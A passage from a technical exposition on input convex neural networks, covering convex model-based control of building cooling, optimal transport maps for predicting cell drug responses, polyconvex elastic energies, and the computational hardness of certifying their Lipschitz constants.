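The joint distribution function of two event times must satisfy the supermodular inequality as well as being monotone. For example, a function that is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners of the unit square is monotone, but it gives the square a probability of $1-1-1+0=-1$. Non-negative ReLU networks satisfy the inequality automatically, but adding a final sigmoid can violate it.

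### Control by convex optimisation

A controller for a building's cooling system can use a model to predict the cost of each possible plan and then choose the cheapest. If the model is an ordinary ReLU network, finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard. For a ReLU ICNN it takes only polynomial time, as Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) recall in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. One way to do it is to translate the ICNN into a linear programme, as described earlier.

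Most plans cover several time steps, and the predicted state after one step is an input to the next. If that state is a convex function of the controls, the next prediction is guaranteed to be convex in them only if it also never decreases as the state increases. An ICNN's activations must meet the same condition. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2019) therefore made all the weights in their recurrent network non-negative and gave it each control input along with its negative. The prediction is then convex in the controls without having to be monotone in them.

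In a simulated building, their controller used up to 20% less energy than one based on a linear model. In simulated robot locomotion, it performed over 10% better than a leading model-based reinforcement learning method and took a fifth of the time. Bünning and colleagues tested a similar controller in a real Swiss apartment in 2021. In two five-day cooling trials, it kept the rooms within the comfort limits while minimising the energy used for cooling. Ten days in one apartment are too few to estimate long-term savings.

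Convexity makes upper limits on a prediction easy to handle, but not lower limits. If the predicted temperature is $19+u^2$, keeping it below 23 means keeping $u$ between −2 and 2. Keeping it above 20 means choosing $u$ below −1 or above 1, and these two ranges do not form a convex set. The method suits cooling better than heating, because cooling uses energy to keep the temperature below an upper limit.

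The optimiser's plan is also optimal only for the model. If the true cost is far from convex, no ICNN can fit it closely, and the plan that minimises the modelled cost may work poorly in the building.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport is the problem of finding a map that turns one probability distribution into another with the smallest average squared distance moved. If the starting distribution has a density, the best map is the gradient of a convex function (Brenier's theorem). Gagneux and colleagues name this result as one of the main reasons for training convex networks.

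On a line, the theorem means that the map preserves order. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 5 gives a total squared distance of 4 + 16 = 20, while the crossed assignment, 0 to 5 and 1 to 2, gives 25 + 1 = 26. In higher dimensions, the earlier gradient inequality for convex functions rules out the same kind of crossing.

Makkuva and colleagues (2020) find the map by training two ICNNs. Since $\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2x\cdot y$, the cheapest pairing of starting points $x$ with target points $y$ has the largest average $x\cdot y$. For any function $f$, every pairing satisfies

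$$x\cdot y\le f(x)+f^*(y),\qquad f^*(y)=\max_z\bigl(z\cdot y-f(z)\bigr).$$

Equality holds when $f$ is convex and $y=\nabla f(x)$. One network represents $f$, and training lowers the average of the right-hand side. Computing $f^*$ requires solving a maximisation problem for each $y$, so the gradient of a second network supplies an approximate maximiser $z$.

ReLU is a poor activation for this purpose because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each affine piece. If the network has ten pieces, its gradient maps a continuous distribution to at most ten points. A smooth convex activation such as softplus avoids this.

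Bunne and colleagues (2023) used transport maps to predict how individual cells respond to drugs. Measuring a cell destroys it, so biologists can observe treated and untreated populations but never the same cell before and after treatment. The learned map predicts the treated state of each untreated cell. The predicted populations matched the measured ones more closely than earlier methods' predictions did, and the method also worked for lupus patients whose data were not used in training.

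We can check only the populations, and the pairing of individual cells depends on the assumption that they change as little as possible. Suppose a drug raises a protein from level 1 to 3 in half the cells and lowers it from 3 to 1 in the rest. The populations before and after treatment are then identical, so the optimal map leaves every cell unchanged and predicts no effect.

### Elastic energies

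The energy stored in a deformed elastic material depends on its strain, and the stress is the derivative of this energy. If the energy function has the wrong shape, there may be no deformation that minimises the total energy, only a sequence of deformations with ever finer oscillations whose energies approach the infimum. Gammer builds networks that represent *symmetric polyconvex* energy functions, a property that, together with suitable growth conditions, guarantees that a minimiser exists.

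In two dimensions, such an energy is a convex function of the strain and its determinant, and it never increases as the determinant grows. If the principal strains are $x$ and $y$, the determinant is $xy$, so the energy $-xy$ is allowed. This energy is not convex in the strain alone, because it equals $-x^2$ along the line $x=y$, so an ICNN that received only the strain could not represent it. Gammer's network takes both the strain and its determinant as inputs.

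In one test, the network learned the energy

$$(x+y)^2+3(x-y)^2+(x-y)^4$$

from stresses at 100 points. Training took about two seconds on a laptop. The fit followed the steep fourth-power growth closely but was less precise along $x=y$, where the energy changes much less.

The other test used a two-phase material whose energy is the smaller of two quadratic functions. Such materials can lower their energy by forming fine mixtures of the phases. The largest symmetric polyconvex function below the original energy, its *envelope*, gives a lower bound on the energy of these mixtures. Gammer trained the network to stay close to the original energy, with a penalty wherever the network's output exceeded it.

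Along $x=y$, the exact envelope contains the term $-4x^2$ between about $x=0.11$ and $x=2.29$, so it bends downwards there. After three minutes of training, the network matched the envelope to within 5% over the interval examined, except very close to zero strain. Between $x=2.3$ and $x=3.6$, the network exceeded the original energy by up to 1%, so it is not a strict lower bound there. The network is symmetric polyconvex by construction, but whether it stays below the original energy depends on training.

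Both tests are in two dimensions, where the energy has to be monotone in only one input. As explained earlier, ReLU networks with restricted signs are universal in that case, so the tests do not measure the benefit of Gammer's different activation in three dimensions, where those networks are not universal.

### Trouble with training and scaling

Gagneux and colleagues note that ICNNs have scaled poorly and that researchers have proposed several variants to make them more expressive. Part of the difficulty is the initialisation problem described earlier for monotone networks. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) derived an initialisation that accounts for the weights' positive average. With it, ICNNs learned faster, generalised better and could be trained without direct connections from the input.

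### Why the sensitivity of a convex network is hard to compute

Engineers who use a network for control also want to know how strongly its output can react to a small change in the input. The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the size of the change in input. For a bias-free ICNN with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^n\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r\cdot x),$$

the gradient at $x$ is the sum of the weight vectors $a_r$ of the active units. If distance is measured in the usual Euclidean way, the Lipschitz constant equals the length of the longest sum that any subset of these vectors can produce. With the vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 1), the longest sum is (0, 4) + (−2, 1) = (−2, 5), so the constant is $\sqrt{29}\approx5.39$.

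Finding the best subset is easy for three vectors but not in general. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proved that deciding whether the constant reaches a given value is NP-complete, even for these simple networks. The problem remains hard when the number of inputs $d$ is small. Known exact algorithms go through the regions on which the network is linear, and a network with 1,000 units and ten inputs can have about $5\times10^{21}$ such regions.

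There is probably no algorithm whose running time is $g(d)$ times a fixed power of the network's size, with an exponent that doesn't depend on $d$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana showed that such an algorithm would give a similarly fast one for finding $k$ mutually connected vertices in a graph, with $k$ in place of $d$, which most complexity theorists consider impossible.

Their proof encodes a search for a pattern in a graph as a search for the longest sum of vectors. For each choice in the search, they place the candidates on a circle as the corners of a polygon and use the polygon's edges as weight vectors. Sums of edges reach the circle only at a corner, so the longest sum must pick out one candidate. Extra coordinates check that the choices agree, because two vectors of length 1 add up to length 2 only if they are equal. A pattern with $k$ vertices needs only $11k+1$ inputs.

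Das and colleagues proved the same kind of hardness for distances measured by any $L_p$ norm with $p$ rational and $1 < p < \infty$. They also concluded that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method, but only under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis in October, so the conclusion is no longer supported. The hardness result still holds because it needs only the assumption about connected vertices. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under $FPT \neq W[1]$* recovers some other lower bounds from that assumption.

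Approximation is easier if the required accuracy is fixed, such as at a 10% error, because there are then algorithms whose running time has the desired form. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved, under the same assumption, that the time cannot be $g(d)$ times a fixed power of the network's size and of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative error.

Other measures of distance avoid the difficulty. If the size of an input change is the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates, the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope in any single input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how to compute it in polynomial time for an ICNN of any depth. If the size is instead the largest change in any coordinate, the computation time is $2^d$ times a polynomial.

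For a network with one hidden layer, finding the largest slope in any single input requires only addition. For each coordinate, we sum the positive entries of the weight vectors and, separately, the negative ones, then take the largest absolute value among all these sums. In the example this gives 5. With $d$ inputs, the Euclidean constant is between this number and $\sqrt d$ times it, so here it lies between 5 and 7.07. With 100 inputs, the upper limit would be ten times the lower one.
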